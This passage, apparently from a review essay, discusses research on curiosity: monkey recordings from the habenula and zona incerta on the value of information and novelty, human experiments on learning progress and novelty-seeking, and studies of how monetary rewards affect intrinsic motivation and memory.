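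The recordings do not show that these neurons feed the habenula. A minority of neurons in the pallidum already carried something close to total value, and Bromberg-Martin and colleagues acknowledge that these could supply most of the habenula's relevant input. The researchers also recorded 185 neurons in the subthalamic nucleus, which connects to both regions. These neurons combined fewer features than those in the pallidum, so not every input to the habenula merges the features.

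Small variations in the habenula's activity predicted the monkeys' choices. When a neuron responded to an offer as if it were worse than usual, the monkey was less likely to choose that offer, especially if it was the second of the two and the monkey was about to decide. The researchers then passed a weak current into the habenula for half a second while one offer was on the screen. Current during the second offer made the monkeys choose it less often, an effect equivalent to removing 0.164 ml of juice from the offer for animal R and 0.036 ml for the other monkey. Current during the first offer had no reliable effect.

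The stimulation result is good evidence that the habenula influences decisions, although the current may also have excited fibres passing through it. It is weaker evidence that the habenula carries the value of information, because the current lowered the value of the whole offer and would have done so even if the habenula carried only the value of juice. The evidence for a common currency comes from the recordings, which suggest that information and juice have partly separate signals upstream that merge before the choice. The recordings are weaker evidence on whether a monkey learns separate value estimates for the two, because the bars showed it most of what it needed to judge each new offer.

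### Information as a reward or as a way to enjoy juice

*To know or not to know?*, a review of curiosity in animals, describes one interpretation of such findings, in which information acts as a reward in its own right. A rival account needs only juice and the pleasure of looking forward to it. Iigaya, Story and colleagues (2016), in *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice*, start from the idea that waiting for something good is itself enjoyable, which economists call savouring. They propose that a surprise makes the savouring more intense. In their model, the value of a symbol that announces a reward is

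Q = η V(anticipation) + V(reward), where η = η₀ + c|δ|

Here η is the weight given to savouring, η₀ is its ordinary level, δ is the prediction error that the symbol causes, and c sets how strongly surprise boosts savouring.

If rewards of 1 and 0 are equally likely and only the change in expected reward counts as surprise, good news produces an error of +0.5, which adds 0.5c to the weight on savouring. Bad news is just as surprising, but it leaves no reward to savour. If A is the discounted pleasure of anticipating a reward of 1, the informative option is worth 0.5 × 0.5c × A = 0.25cA more than the uninformative one. The monkey chooses the informative option because good news makes the wait more enjoyable, although information has no value of its own.

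This account explains why timing matters, because a longer wait leaves more time for savouring, at least until discounting outweighs it. In earlier experiments, pigeons sometimes chose an informative option with a 50% chance of food over certain food, but only when the delay was long enough. Iigaya and colleagues confirmed that people also prefer advance information more strongly when the wait for the reward is longer. Their model also fitted earlier recordings from the habenula. *The value of what's to come*, a later brain-imaging study, found that activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked the pleasure of anticipation separately from the expected reward. The dopamine regions of the midbrain responded to changes in the two together.

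The amounts of reward that monkeys gave up for information in 2024 fit savouring fairly well, but not completely. If the two possible rewards are m + s and m − s, the same calculation gives information an extra value of csmA. Information should therefore be worth more when the reward is more uncertain (a larger s) and when the average reward is larger (a larger m). Bromberg-Martin and colleagues found the effect of uncertainty in all four monkeys, but the value of information rose with the average reward in only two of them and fell in one. That counts against this simple version of the model. The model might still hold if monkeys judge a drink against what they are used to, because a small drink would then be a disappointment instead of a small pleasure.

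If savouring fully explains why the monkeys want information, they want it because they like juice, and it is unsurprising that information and juice share a signal. Even if information is a reward in its own right, how much subjects gave up for it in these experiments depended on how much juice or money was at stake. A better test of whether cognitive reward has its own system would use a stimulus that gives the animal no information about food or drink.

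### New pictures and the zona incerta

Four of the researchers on the 2024 habenula experiment had earlier worked on such a test, also at Washington University in St. Louis. A monkey looked at a spot in the centre of a screen while a familiar abstract pattern appeared to the left or right. When the spot disappeared, the monkey could look anywhere. As soon as the monkey looked at the pattern, it changed into another picture. Two of the patterns became a picture the monkey had never seen, and two others became a familiar picture. The monkey got the same juice at the same time whatever it did.

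All four monkeys looked sooner at the patterns that led to new pictures. They had already learned what each pattern led to, so they were responding to the expected new picture rather than to any novelty in the pattern. In a separate test, three of the monkeys could choose between the two kinds of pattern, and each chose the kind that led to a new picture more often than chance.

The researchers looked in the zona incerta, a strip of cells above the subthalamic nucleus, for activity that predicted a new picture. Many neurons became more active before the monkey moved its eyes to a pattern that would reveal a new picture. They also responded when a new picture appeared without warning. These responses were strongest when the picture was on the opposite side from the neuron, and they grew as the eye movement approached, so their activity carried the information needed to direct the monkey's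 gaze. Of the 103 neurons, 24 distinguished novelty from familiarity.

The researchers also recorded from 158 neurons in the habenula and 32 presumed dopamine neurons. On average, neither group distinguished new pictures, or the promise of them, from familiar ones. The recordings were good enough to detect responses to reward, since the dopamine neurons fired more for unexpected juice and the habenula neurons fired less. Individually, only two dopamine neurons distinguished novelty, about as many as a 5% test would produce by chance. In the habenula, 16 neurons did, twice as many as expected by chance, and 12 of those fired less for novelty, as habenula neurons usually do for juice. A small novelty signal in the habenula therefore remains possible.

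To test whether the zona incerta affects behaviour, the researchers injected a drug that silences neurons into one side of it in two monkeys. Over 11 sessions, the monkeys' bias towards novelty fell for pictures on the side of the screen opposite the injection, but not reliably for pictures on the same side. It did not fall in 17 sham sessions without an injection. Sleepiness or reduced thirst should have affected both sides. Electrical stimulation of the zona incerta also made the monkeys look sooner towards the opposite side, while stimulation of neighbouring regions did not. This shows that the zona incerta can move the eyes, but not that stimulating it made novelty more attractive.

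Signals that a new picture is coming may reach the zona incerta from the temporal cortex. Among 17 other brain regions, neurons that responded both to new pictures and to signs that one was coming were most common in a part of the temporal cortex involved in recognising objects (64 of 932 neurons). Their signals appeared earlier than those in the zona incerta and contained less information about where the monkey was going to look. Tracing dye also showed nerve fibres running from this part of the cortex to the zona incerta. In this task, novelty therefore appears to have its own source, learned predictions and route to an action.

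A similar circuit may exist in mice. Inhibitory neurons in the medial zona incerta of mice are sensitive to the arousal caused by new objects and unfamiliar animals, and they influence whether the mouse approaches a new object. In monkeys, however, most of the novelty neurons were in a different part of the zona incerta, which has few inhibitory neurons of this type. The region may support novelty seeking in both species through different cells.

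### Why human scans pointed to dopamine

Earlier brain scans of people had suggested that the dopamine system treats novelty as a reward. New pictures raised activity in and around the substantia nigra, which contains many dopamine neurons, and so did a familiar cue that had come to predict new pictures. *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* (Wittmann, Daw and colleagues, 2008) then linked novelty to choice. Fifteen people repeatedly picked one of four landscape photographs, each with its own hidden chance of paying a pound. They had seen half of the photographs before the task, but the familiar and new photographs were equally likely to pay.

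The participants' choices fitted a model in which each photograph started with a value estimate and every win or loss then adjusted it. On average, the estimate started at 41 pence for new photographs and 37 pence for familiar ones, so novelty added a bonus of about 4 pence. Participants varied widely, and some preferred the familiar photographs. Activity in the ventral striatum, which receives signals from dopamine neurons, followed both the ordinary reward prediction error and the extra error that the novelty bonus produced.

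In this model, novelty raises the starting estimate of future money instead of having its own value estimate. Experience then corrects that starting estimate. If a new photograph pays nothing the first time, the prediction error is −0.41 instead of −0.37, so the estimate falls further and the novelty bonus begins to disappear. The human result is therefore closer to a single value estimate than to the arrangement in the monkeys.

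The money may explain much of the difference, because a new photograph might pay well and a person who seeks it may be seeking money. In the monkeys' task, a new picture never led to more juice. Dopamine neurons in monkeys do respond to new objects when the animal has yet to learn the objects' reward values. They also respond briefly to almost any conspicuous event, before a second part of the response reflects the event's value. That brief first response could account for some earlier reports that the neurons respond to novelty.

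The scans also can't show which neurons were active. Wittmann and colleagues note that the striatal activity might reflect a decision made in another region, though drug studies suggest that dopamine contributes to such signals. The monkey experiment sampled only 32 dopamine neurons, nearly all from two animals and all from the substantia nigra. Dopamine neurons in the neighbouring ventral tegmental area might behave differently.

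### Why juice news and new pictures might differ

The simplest explanation for the conflict is that the habenula and dopamine neurons signal both juice and information about juice. A symbol that predicts a big drink changes what the monkey expects to drink, whereas a new picture does not. If so, there is no general system for cognitive reward. The same system would handle food, drink and information about them, while the zona incerta would handle novelty for its own sake.

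Another explanation is that the signals merge only when an animal has to trade one reward against another. In the 2024 experiment, the monkeys had to decide how much juice to give up for information. In the novelty experiment they gave up nothing, and the main measure was how soon they looked. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the habenula responds too late to control quick glances at simple options, though it influences slower decisions. They also describe a separate network, including the pallidum, that predicts when information will arrive and directs the eyes towards it. Information may therefore have its own fast route to the eyes too, and its signal may combine with the juice signal in the habenula only when the monkey has to weigh the two rewards.

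The 2009 experiment suggests that the lack of a trade-off can't by itself explain why the dopamine neurons ignored novelty. Its monkeys never gave up water for information, and on some trials they had only one target to look at, yet their dopamine neurons still distinguished the informative target from the uninformative one. This evidence is not decisive, because those trials were mixed in with trials that offered a choice, and the monkeys may have been evaluating every target in case they had to choose. In the novelty experiment, the choice test was a separate task.

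The monkeys may also have valued new pictures too little to produce a detectable signal. Dopamine neurons responded more strongly to information on days when a monkey preferred it more. The researchers showed that monkeys liked new pictures, but did not measure how much juice they would give up to see one. If it were a tenth of what they would give up for information, a common currency would contain only a small novelty signal, and a sample of 32 dopamine neurons might be too small to detect it.

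### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could settle much of this by varying the juice in the 2024 task to measure how much of it a monkey will give up for a new picture. Each offer would show its possible amounts of juice as before, but one texture would promise a new picture after the choice and another a familiar one. The researchers could then adjust how uncertain the juice outcome is and how early the monkey learns it, until the monkey gives up the same amount of juice for early information as for a new picture. In other trials the monkey would get the same juice whatever it did, and the researchers would measure only how soon it looked. Throughout, they would record from the habenula, dopamine neurons and the zona incerta of the same animals.

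The three explanations predict different responses in the habenula:

| Explanation | New picture, paid for in juice | Early news about juice, paid for in juice | Early news about juice, free |
|---|---|---|---|
| It signals only juice and news about juice | No response | Response | Response |
| Rewards merge only when the animal must trade them | Response | Response | No response |
| It signals every reward in proportion to its value | Response, same size as for news | Response | Response |

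The first column matters most. If a monkey regularly gives up juice for new pictures and the habenula still does not respond to their novelty, the habenula does not carry the total value of an offer, and some other region must combine novelty with juice. The researchers could then silence the zona incerta. If the monkey then gave up less juice for new pictures but the same amount for information, the zona incerta would be contributing to the value of novelty as well as to the speed of a glance. They would have to test offers on both sides of the screen, because the drug might only slow the monkey's glances to one side.

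To separate novelty from information, the researchers could let a monkey give up some juice to learn early which of two familiar pictures it was about to see. Neither picture would affect the juice it received afterwards, so a response in the habenula would mean that the habenula can signal the value of information about something other than reward. The researchers could also repeat the test after letting the monkey drink its fill. Early information about juice should then lose value along with the juice, especially if savouring explains its appeal, whereas a monkey that wants new pictures for their own sake should keep looking for them.

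## People choosing what to learn

A monkey can learn about upcoming juice, or see a new picture, in a single glance. People also spend weeks or years on activities such as learning a language or an instrument, so they must choose which ones to pursue. If they seek learning progress, as Kaplan and Oudeyer proposed for children, they should favour whatever they are improving at fastest and give up on what they cannot learn.

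Early evidence from adults did not fit this. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2014 experiment in which Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb let people choose freely among 64 games. How much players said they had improved at a game was unrelated to what they chose next. They tended to move from easier to harder games and preferred new games to familiar ones. But people may be poor judges of their own improvement, so later experimenters calculated it from their participants' guesses.

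### A game with one unlearnable option

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik et al., 2021) analysed the choices of 382 people in an online game. In each of 250 rounds, the player picked one of four families of cartoon monsters, saw a member of that family, guessed which of two foods it liked, and learned immediately whether the guess was right. In the easy family, the monsters differed in one feature, such as the size of a flame, which determined the food. In the medium family, two features varied but only one mattered, and in the hard family, the food depended on a combination of two features. In the random family, the computer picked the food at random each time, so there was nothing to learn. Players were told only that a monster's appearance might predict what it ate.

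Every player first practised 15 rounds with each family. The researchers told 196 of the players to learn as much as they could about all four families and announced a test at the end. They gave the other 186 no goal and did not mention a test. Everyone received a dollar, however well they did.

| Family | Share of rounds, test announced | Share of rounds, no test |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 21% | 33% |
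| Medium | 19% | 21% |
| Hard | 23% | 22% |
| Random | 37% | 23% |

The announced test made people more ambitious, with mixed results. Of the 196 people who expected it, 88 mastered all three learnable families, which meant getting 13 of 15 guesses right. Of the 186 who weren't asked to learn anything, 52 reached that standard. But the players who expected a test also spent over a third of their rounds on the random family. Among players who didn't master all three, those expecting a test had mostly tried families that were too hard, while the others had mostly stuck to easy ones.

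To find out what guided the choices, Ten and colleagues calculated two quantities from a player's last 15 guesses in each family. The success rate was the share of correct guesses. Learning progress was the difference between the success rate in the first ten of those guesses and in the last nine, ignoring whether it had gone up or down. The value of a family to the player was then

U = w₁ × success rate + w₂ × learning progress

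and a family with a higher value was more likely to be the player's next choice. The researchers estimated the weights w₁ and w₂ for each player and compared this model with models that used only one of the two quantities, and with random choice. They scored the models on a measure that penalises extra parameters and on which lower is better. The combined model averaged 492, against 693 for random choice. It had the best score for 71% of the players who expected a test and 74% of those who did not, although for some of them the lead was too small to mean much.

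These scores show that learning progress helps to predict what people choose, but not that people seek it. When the researchers scaled the weights to lie between −1 and 1, the average weight on progress was only 0.06 with a test and 0.08 without. The weights varied so widely (a standard deviation of about 0.64) that many players must have had negative ones, meaning that they tended to avoid families in which their success rate was changing. The data are therefore much stronger evidence that some people pursue progress than that people in general do. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* likewise warns that group averages can hide individuals' reasons for exploring.

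The average weight on success rate depended on the instructions. It was +0.26 for players who were not told to expect a test, who leaned towards what they were good at, and −0.23 for players who were. The weight on progress was nearly the same in both groups, and across players it was unrelated to the weight on success rate.

Pursuing progress seemed to help players learn. Among those whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought low success rates. After about 80 rounds, the players who sought low success rates increasingly chose the random family over the hard one. Ten and colleagues conclude that paying attention to progress leads people to avoid what they cannot learn. But learning could also cause the apparent preference for progress. A player who starts to work out the hard rule will improve at the hard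 family and may keep choosing it for some other reason, and the model will still assign that player a high weight on progress.

### When people leave and where they go

Poli and colleagues studied the decision to stop an activity separately from the choice of the next one. They had 55 people play an online game of hide-and-seek with three cartoon characters. The player clicked on a character, which hid behind a long hedge, and then guessed where it would reappear. One character's hiding places were scattered around a spot that seldom moved. Another's were clustered around a spot that moved often, and the third fell between the two. Players could switch characters whenever they liked, and correct guesses earned nothing.

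The researchers estimated the prediction error on every trial using a model of an efficient learner, adjusted to fit the players' guesses. Learning progress was the previous error minus the current one, so a drop in error from 30 units to 10 counted as progress of +20. When progress was one standard deviation higher, players were about 12% less likely to leave the character. They became more likely to leave as time passed since their last switch. The current character's novelty had no clear effect on when they left.

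Novelty mattered more than expected progress when players chose where to go next. If one of the two other characters was one standard deviation more novel, meaning that the player had spent less time with it, the odds of choosing it more than doubled. An equivalent difference in expected progress raised the odds by 27%. The effect of novelty weakened as the game went on. Players had not improved with the character whose hiding places were scattered, and afterwards they tended to name it as their least favourite.

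Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) found much the same in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, in which 102 four-year-olds played a touchscreen version. The children chose activities that were more novel and offered more learning progress, and the children with a stronger interest in progress learned better.

The adult study's measure of progress has a weakness: it covers only two guesses. A player whose latest guess was nearly right will usually score high on progress, so someone who stays may just be enjoying a success. Expected progress has a similar problem. It was the player's latest error on a character minus the model's prediction of the next error, so it was high when the player had just done unusually badly on that character. Players may have returned to such a character because they expected to improve, or because they wanted to make up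 for a bad miss. The analysis did not include the size of the error as a separate influence, though doing so might have helped to tell these motives apart.

### A skill that is getting worse

Ten and colleagues counted a fall in the success rate as learning progress, whereas Poli and colleagues counted a rise in errors as negative progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue in *Why learning progress needs absolute values* that both improvement and decline should count as positive progress. Their main reason comes from machine learning, where an agent needs to return to a task that has changed or that it has begun to forget.

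For example, suppose a pianist divides her practice between a new waltz, a sonata she has neglected and a scale she knows well:

| Piece | Wrong notes last month | Wrong notes now | Signed progress (points) | Absolute progress (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waltz | 30% | 20% | +10 | 10 |
| Sonata | 5% | 20% | −15 | 15 |
| Scale | 5% | 5% | 0 | 0 |

If the musician follows signed progress, she practises the waltz and keeps forgetting the sonata. Her progress on the sonata is negative, so she ranks it last, below a scale she has already mastered. If she follows absolute progress, she practises the sonata first. If a week of practice then cuts her wrong notes from 20% to 8%, her progress is 12 percentage points by either measure. Both measures would then keep her practising the sonata, so signed progress fails only because it never leads her to start.

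Absolute progress also has a drawback, because random variation inflates it. In the monster game, a player's true success rate on the random family is 50% throughout. Lucky and unlucky runs cancel out in signed progress, which averages zero, but they add up in absolute progress. With the 15-guess window that Ten and colleagues used, chance alone produces an average absolute progress of about 0.14, as much as a real improvement of 14 percentage points, while a family on which the player never errs gives exactly zero. A learner who followed this measure would prefer pure noise to a mastered skill, a mild form of the noisy-TV problem that learning progress was meant to solve. Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025) note in *The Curious U*, a review of theories of curiosity, that longer windows make measures of progress less noisy but slower.

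Chartouny and colleagues also argue that absolute progress describes people better. They cite an experiment in which the share of exploratory responses rose from 5% to 40% within a few trials of a change in the task, then slowly fell. They also cite research showing that infants explore objects that have surprised them. However, the people in the experiment were still doing the same task, so the result does not show that they would choose it over another, and the infants may have been responding to the surprise itself. An arithmetic experiment by Sayalı and colleagues is stronger evidence because it compared the two formulas directly, and absolute progress explained both behaviour and pupil size better. One experiment is not enough to establish a general rule, though, and Chartouny and colleagues themselves call for studies that test the competing formulas on the same task.

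### Searching for money among random pictures

In both the monster game and the hedge game, players had only a few options, including the random one, and soon knew them well. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a larger world where 57 people searched for money. Players saw a picture with three discs below it and clicked one to move to another picture. A chain of six pictures led to a goal, and wrong turns led to two trap pictures from which the player had to start the chain again. At the fourth picture, one disc led to a region of 50 pictures. From any of these, two discs led to another of the 50 at random, and the third always led back to the chain.

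Players had to reach a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the researchers had set the odds so that each player reached the same goal every time. Players who kept finding the 2-franc goal therefore had good reason to look for a better one, unlike those who found the 4-franc goal.

The players with the 2-franc goal searched longest and spent the most time among the random pictures. Their searches did not get shorter between the second round and the fifth. Some players with the 4-franc goal also went back to the random pictures, although they could not earn more by doing so. Confusion does not explain this well, because 30 of the 57 players could afterwards draw the whole route from the traps to the last picture before the goal, and most of the others remembered much of it.

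Modirshanechi and colleagues compared four learning models that differed only in what made the agent explore. One was rewarded for novelty, another for information gain about where the discs led, and another for surprise at where it ended up. The last had no intrinsic reward and explored because it started with optimistic estimates of the money. They fitted each model to two-thirds of the players and tested it on the rest. The novelty model did best in all three groups of players, and the information-gain model came second overall. Given a player's earlier moves, the novelty model predicted over 40% of the choices in the first round and over 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for a random guess.

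Novelty lasts in the random region because the region is large. After 100 moves among its 50 pictures, a player has seen each about twice, and may have seen the pictures on the chain far more often. The random pictures are still the rarer ones, so an agent that seeks novelty goes back to them. An agent that seeks information gain eventually loses interest, because it learns less with each visit about where the discs lead. The researchers did not test a learning-progress model itself, but they expect one to behave like information gain, since both signals fade with experience.

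People are therefore susceptible to one version of the noisy-TV problem. Unlike viewers of a screen full of static, the players chose when to move on, and each move brought a distinct picture. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare this to changing channels or endlessly scrolling on social media. The players in the hedge game, by contrast, disliked the character whose movements they could not predict. A steady supply of new things may therefore attract people much more than unpredictability alone. The hope of more money also played a part, because players spent less time among the random pictures when their known goal was worth more.

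The novelty model learns separate value estimates for money and novelty and combines them only when it chooses an action. All the models with an intrinsic reward shared this design, and the researchers did not compare it with a model that learns from the sum of the two rewards. The good fit is therefore evidence that novelty motivates people, but not that their brains keep separate value estimates. The model has about 30 parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues caution that it may summarise the behaviour without describing how people think.

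### Why different studies find different signals

People might pursue progress in one experiment and novelty in another because the tasks reward different strategies. *Novelty is not surprise*, which reports an earlier experiment without a random region, also found that novelty best explained how people searched for a goal. It suggests that people asked to draw an accurate map might seek uncertainty instead. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues tested this kind of idea with simulated agents in many artificial environments. Seeking information gain usually worked best for discovering every state and building an accurate model of the environment, while seeking novelty worked best for visiting all states evenly. An agent that sought both did nearly as well as the best agent on every measure. People may not use the strategies that worked best in these simulations.

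Novelty and progress can also be hard to tell apart. Many skills improve fastest at the start. If competence b after practice time t is

b = 1 − e^(−αt)

where α is the speed of learning, then competence rises at a rate of α(1 − b), which is highest when b is zero. Someone who pursued progress would choose the newest activity and look like a novelty seeker. For a skill with an S-shaped learning curve, the rate is αb(1 − b), which peaks when b is 0.5, and the same person would seem to like medium difficulty. This may be part of the reason why novelty influenced the players in the hedge game more than expected progress did. A character they had seldom played with might simply have looked like one they could still learn a lot about.

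Curiosity can peak at partial knowledge without any tracking of progress at all. Ten and colleagues' 2025 review discusses Berlyne's theory that curiosity comes from conflict between possible answers:

curiosity ∝ average strength of the answers × uncertainty among them

Someone with no idea which planet is the hottest might consider all eight, each with a strength of 0.1. The uncertainty is 3 bits, so the product of strength and uncertainty is 0.3. Someone torn between Venus and Mercury, each with a strength of 0.8, has only 1 bit of uncertainty but a product of 0.8. Someone who knows that it is Venus has no uncertainty and no curiosity. The person with partial knowledge is often the one who would learn most easily, and according to the review, such mechanisms could lead people to progress without comparing their past and present performance.

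The random monsters can help separate conflict from progress as motives. If both foods keep seeming equally plausible, the conflict never ends, so a person driven by conflict should stay, while a person driven by real progress should leave. Some players in the monster game stayed and others left, which again suggests that people differ in what drives them.

Expected usefulness is another possible explanation for what people choose to learn. In a theory by Dubey and Griffiths, also covered in the review, the benefit of studying something is the chance of needing it multiplied by how much studying it would raise one's confidence. A student who expects a test on a hard topic may work at it with no interest in the topic or in her own progress. The players who expected a test on the monsters had a practical reason to learn, as did the people hoping for a goal worth more than 2 francs. The players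 who expected no test had much less practical reason, so their choices are better evidence of curiosity, though some may have wanted to get through 250 rounds with little effort.

Effort affects what people do more than how curious they feel. In *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity*, Liquin (2026) asked 419 people across three experiments how curious they were about the answers to trivia questions. In the first experiment, participants knew they would have to press a key either 15 or 60 times to see each answer. Their average curiosity was 3.53 out of 7 for answers that took 15 presses and 3.56 for those that took 60. In the later experiments, participants could choose whether to do the work, and they were less willing when it took more effort, but their curiosity did not change. A player who stays with the easy monsters may therefore be more curious about the hard ones. None of the models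 of progress had a term for effort, and Ten and colleagues suggest that later studies examine it, along with forgetting and the cost of switching.

Boredom is harder to rule out, because it would make people leave both what they have mastered and what they cannot master. Poli and colleagues controlled for the time since the last switch, so their result does not come from people just tiring of a character over time. But a long run of correct guesses could bore someone more than a mixed run of the same length.

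*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* illustrates how the same behaviour can fit many explanations. Adults who explored a game world more successfully also met a greater variety of situations and scored higher on information gain and empowerment (roughly, how many different outcomes a person can bring about). The link with information gain was weaker in children.

Researchers could distinguish several of these accounts by offering people three activities at which they now succeed 70% of the time. Their success rate would have risen from 50% on one, stayed level on another, and fallen from 90% on the third. Someone who cares only about present competence would have no reason to prefer any of them. Someone who seeks signed progress would prefer the improving activity and rank the declining one last, while someone who seeks absolute progress would find those two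 equally attractive. Telling people that none of the activities will come up again would remove most of the reason to choose them for their usefulness.

### No known brain signal of learning progress

Recordings show how monkeys' brains respond to advance information about juice and to new pictures, but there is no comparable evidence for learning progress. Poli and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was unknown whether progress activates reward circuits, and Chartouny and colleagues were still calling for research on its neural correlates in 2024. The link with pupil size in the arithmetic experiment is suggestive but cannot show that progress is rewarding, because pupils also widen with effort and surprise.

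Brain scans taken during practice don't establish that learning progress is rewarding either. In *Early motor skill acquisition in healthy older adults*, activity in several movement areas of the brain was higher in blocks where people performed better, but that activity may reflect the skill itself. A reward signal for progress would have to vary with the rate of improvement even between activities that people perform equally well, so the three activities with equal success rates could be used in a brain scanner as well as in a test of choice. If reward regions responded more to the activity where people were improving than to the one where their performance stayed level, and the people with the strongest responses were also the most likely to choose the improving activity, the evidence that learning progress is a reward would be much like the evidence that news about juice is a reward for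 monkeys.

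## What payment and temptation do to curiosity

Players earned no money for correct guesses in either the monster game or the hedge game. Paying them might have made them more careful, but it might also have made them less willing to play once the money stopped. Psychologists call this loss of interest after payment ends the undermining effect.

In 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published the best-known demonstration that a reward can reduce interest in an activity. They studied 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, the pens were available during free play, with no certificates on offer. The children who had drawn for a promised certificate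 spent about 9% of their time drawing, compared with 17% for those who had received nothing and 18% for those who had received the surprise. The certificate therefore reduced children's interest in drawing only when they knew about it beforehand.

### Which rewards reduce interest

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 experiments. Most measured how long people kept at a task in their free time, comparing people whose reward for it had ended with people who were never rewarded. The table gives the difference between the two groups, measured in standard deviations. A value of −0.40 means that about two-thirds of the unrewarded people spent longer on the task than the average rewarded person.

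| Reward | Free-time activity | Self-reported interest |
|---|---|---|
| Promised for taking part | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Promised for finishing | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Promised for doing well | −0.28 | No reliable effect |
| Praise | +0.33 | +0.31 |

Judy Cameron and David Pierce had reached a different conclusion in 1994 after analyzing 96 experiments. They found that reward did not reduce interest overall and that praise increased it. Reward did harm only when it was tangible and people expected it simply for doing the task, and Cameron and Pierce called even that effect minimal. Deci, Koestner and Ryan objected that this analysis mixed dull tasks with interesting ones. The objection is fair, because people can't lose an interest they never had. It also means that the undermining effect is not a reason to avoid paying people for chores.

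Both sides found that praise helps and that a prize promised merely for taking part does some harm. They disagree about pay for good work. Deci and his colleagues found that it reduces free-time activity, but in an experiment by Robert Eisenberger and colleagues, cited in *The effect of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation on memory formation* (Duan, Fernández and colleagues, 2020), people offered money for meeting a set standard enjoyed the task more and spent more free time on it. The evidence that rewards reduce interest is therefore strongest when the task was interesting to begin with, the reward is tangible and promised in advance, and researchers measure interest after the reward has stopped. Several experiments also found a larger effect when the reward was more conspicuous.

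The University of Reading reported in 2017 that 62.5% of participants in one study thought a group offered a performance-based reward for a game would be keener to play again than a group offered nothing. The group offered nothing was keener, and the participants who guessed wrongly were more confident than those who guessed correctly.

### The stopwatch game

When people do less of a task in their free time, the task may have become less rewarding, or they may have some other reason to stop. Murayama, Matsumoto and colleagues (2010) used brain scans to investigate this in *Neural basis of the undermining effect of monetary reward on intrinsic motivation*. Their participants tried to stop a stopwatch at exactly five seconds, which people find surprisingly absorbing. One group earned money for good performance in the first session but not in the second, and the other group earned no money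 for performance in either. Between sessions, the researchers counted how often people chose to play in their free time.

The group that had earned money played less in its free time. During the first session, the game activated the striatum, a region that responds to many rewards, in both paid and unpaid players. Once the pay stopped, this response disappeared in the formerly paid players. Murayama and colleagues concluded that the brain combines the values of money and the task in one valuation system. If so, the two rewards merge before the choice, as the values of juice and information about it seem to do in monkeys.

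The brain result has replicated less well than the behavioural one. In *Beyond the Undermining Effect*, Ayabe ran a similar experiment in which 54 people played for money, praise or nothing. After the rewards ended, the money group again chose to play less, but the praise group did not. Activity in reward regions during the game held steady in both groups and fell only in the group that was never rewarded. Ayabe reports that Albrecht, Abeler and colleagues (2014), in *The brain correlates of the effects of monetary and verbal rewards on intrinsic motivation*, also did not find the loss of activity after payment.

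Ayabe thinks that liking survived the end of payment but wanting did not. This would resemble the rats that liked sugar but did nothing to get it. It is a reasonable guess, but it treats activity in reward regions as a measure of pleasure, and each group had only 18 people. A fall in activity also need not mean a loss of interest, since *Diminished neural responses predict enhanced intrinsic motivation and sensitivity to external incentive* (Marsden, Ma and colleagues, 2014) found that weaker brain responses went with stronger intrinsic motivation.

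### When pay and interest work together

The undermining effect concerns what people do after the pay ends. While people are still being paid, pay and intrinsic motivation can both improve performance. A 2014 meta-analysis of 40 years of research by Christopher Cerasoli and colleagues found that intrinsic motivation predicted performance whether or not people also had an incentive. It was the better predictor of the quality of their work, while incentives better predicted the quantity. Intrinsic motivation mattered less when the incentive depended directly on performance, which is some sign that the two still compete.

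Experiments on memory show a similar pattern. Murayama and Kuhbandner (2011) suspected that money would help people remember only uninteresting material, because it might interfere with learning interesting facts. In a surprise test a week later, money had raised the share of correct answers from 25% to 45% for uninteresting questions, but only from 55% to 59% for interesting ones. However, the interest ratings came from other people, and the participants may have disagreed with them.

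Duan and colleagues had each of 35 participants rate the questions. The participants then studied 270 answers they didn't know, each worth 0, 1 or 3 euros, and took a test the next day. A computer picked 16 questions at random, and participants earned the money for those they had got right.

| Curiosity about the question | Correct, no money | Correct, 1 euro | Correct, 3 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
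| Low | 38% | 43% | 46% |
| Middle | 51% | 54% | 56% |
| High | 66% | 67% | 68% |

Curiosity affected memory more than money did. The gain from money shrank as curiosity rose, much as Murayama and Kuhbandner had found, but the interaction was not statistically significant. Money did not reduce memory for interesting answers in either experiment. A person who already remembers most of what interests her has less to gain from a bonus, which is a much weaker claim than saying the bonus destroys her interest.

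The scans suggested that the effects of bonuses and curiosity have partly separate sources in the brain. When a question appeared, a larger bonus went with more activity in dopamine-rich areas, while greater curiosity went with activity in parts of the temporal and parietal cortex. But for answers that people later remembered, activity in the nucleus accumbens during the question rose with both bonus size and curiosity.

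### Curiosity as an urge

Curiosity can also lead people to risk their safety and comfort. *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking* (Lau, Sakaki and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2020 experiment from the same laboratory, in which volunteers watched magic tricks and looked at pictures of food. After each trick or picture, they saw the odds of a gamble that could win them the trick's secret or the food, but could bring an electric shock if they lost. People accepted some of these gambles for secrets as well as for food. In both cases, higher activity in the caudate, part of the striatum, predicted that they would take the risk.

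In the 2026 experiment, the information usually made people feel worse, whereas learning the secret of a trick is probably pleasant. On each trial, 38 people chose how many times to pump up a virtual balloon, from 0 to 12. More pumps earned more points, but if they exceeded a hidden limit, the balloon burst and they earned nothing. Afterwards they could ask to see the limit, but they had to wait up to six seconds for it. Someone whose balloon had survived would almost always discover that a few more pumps would have earned more.

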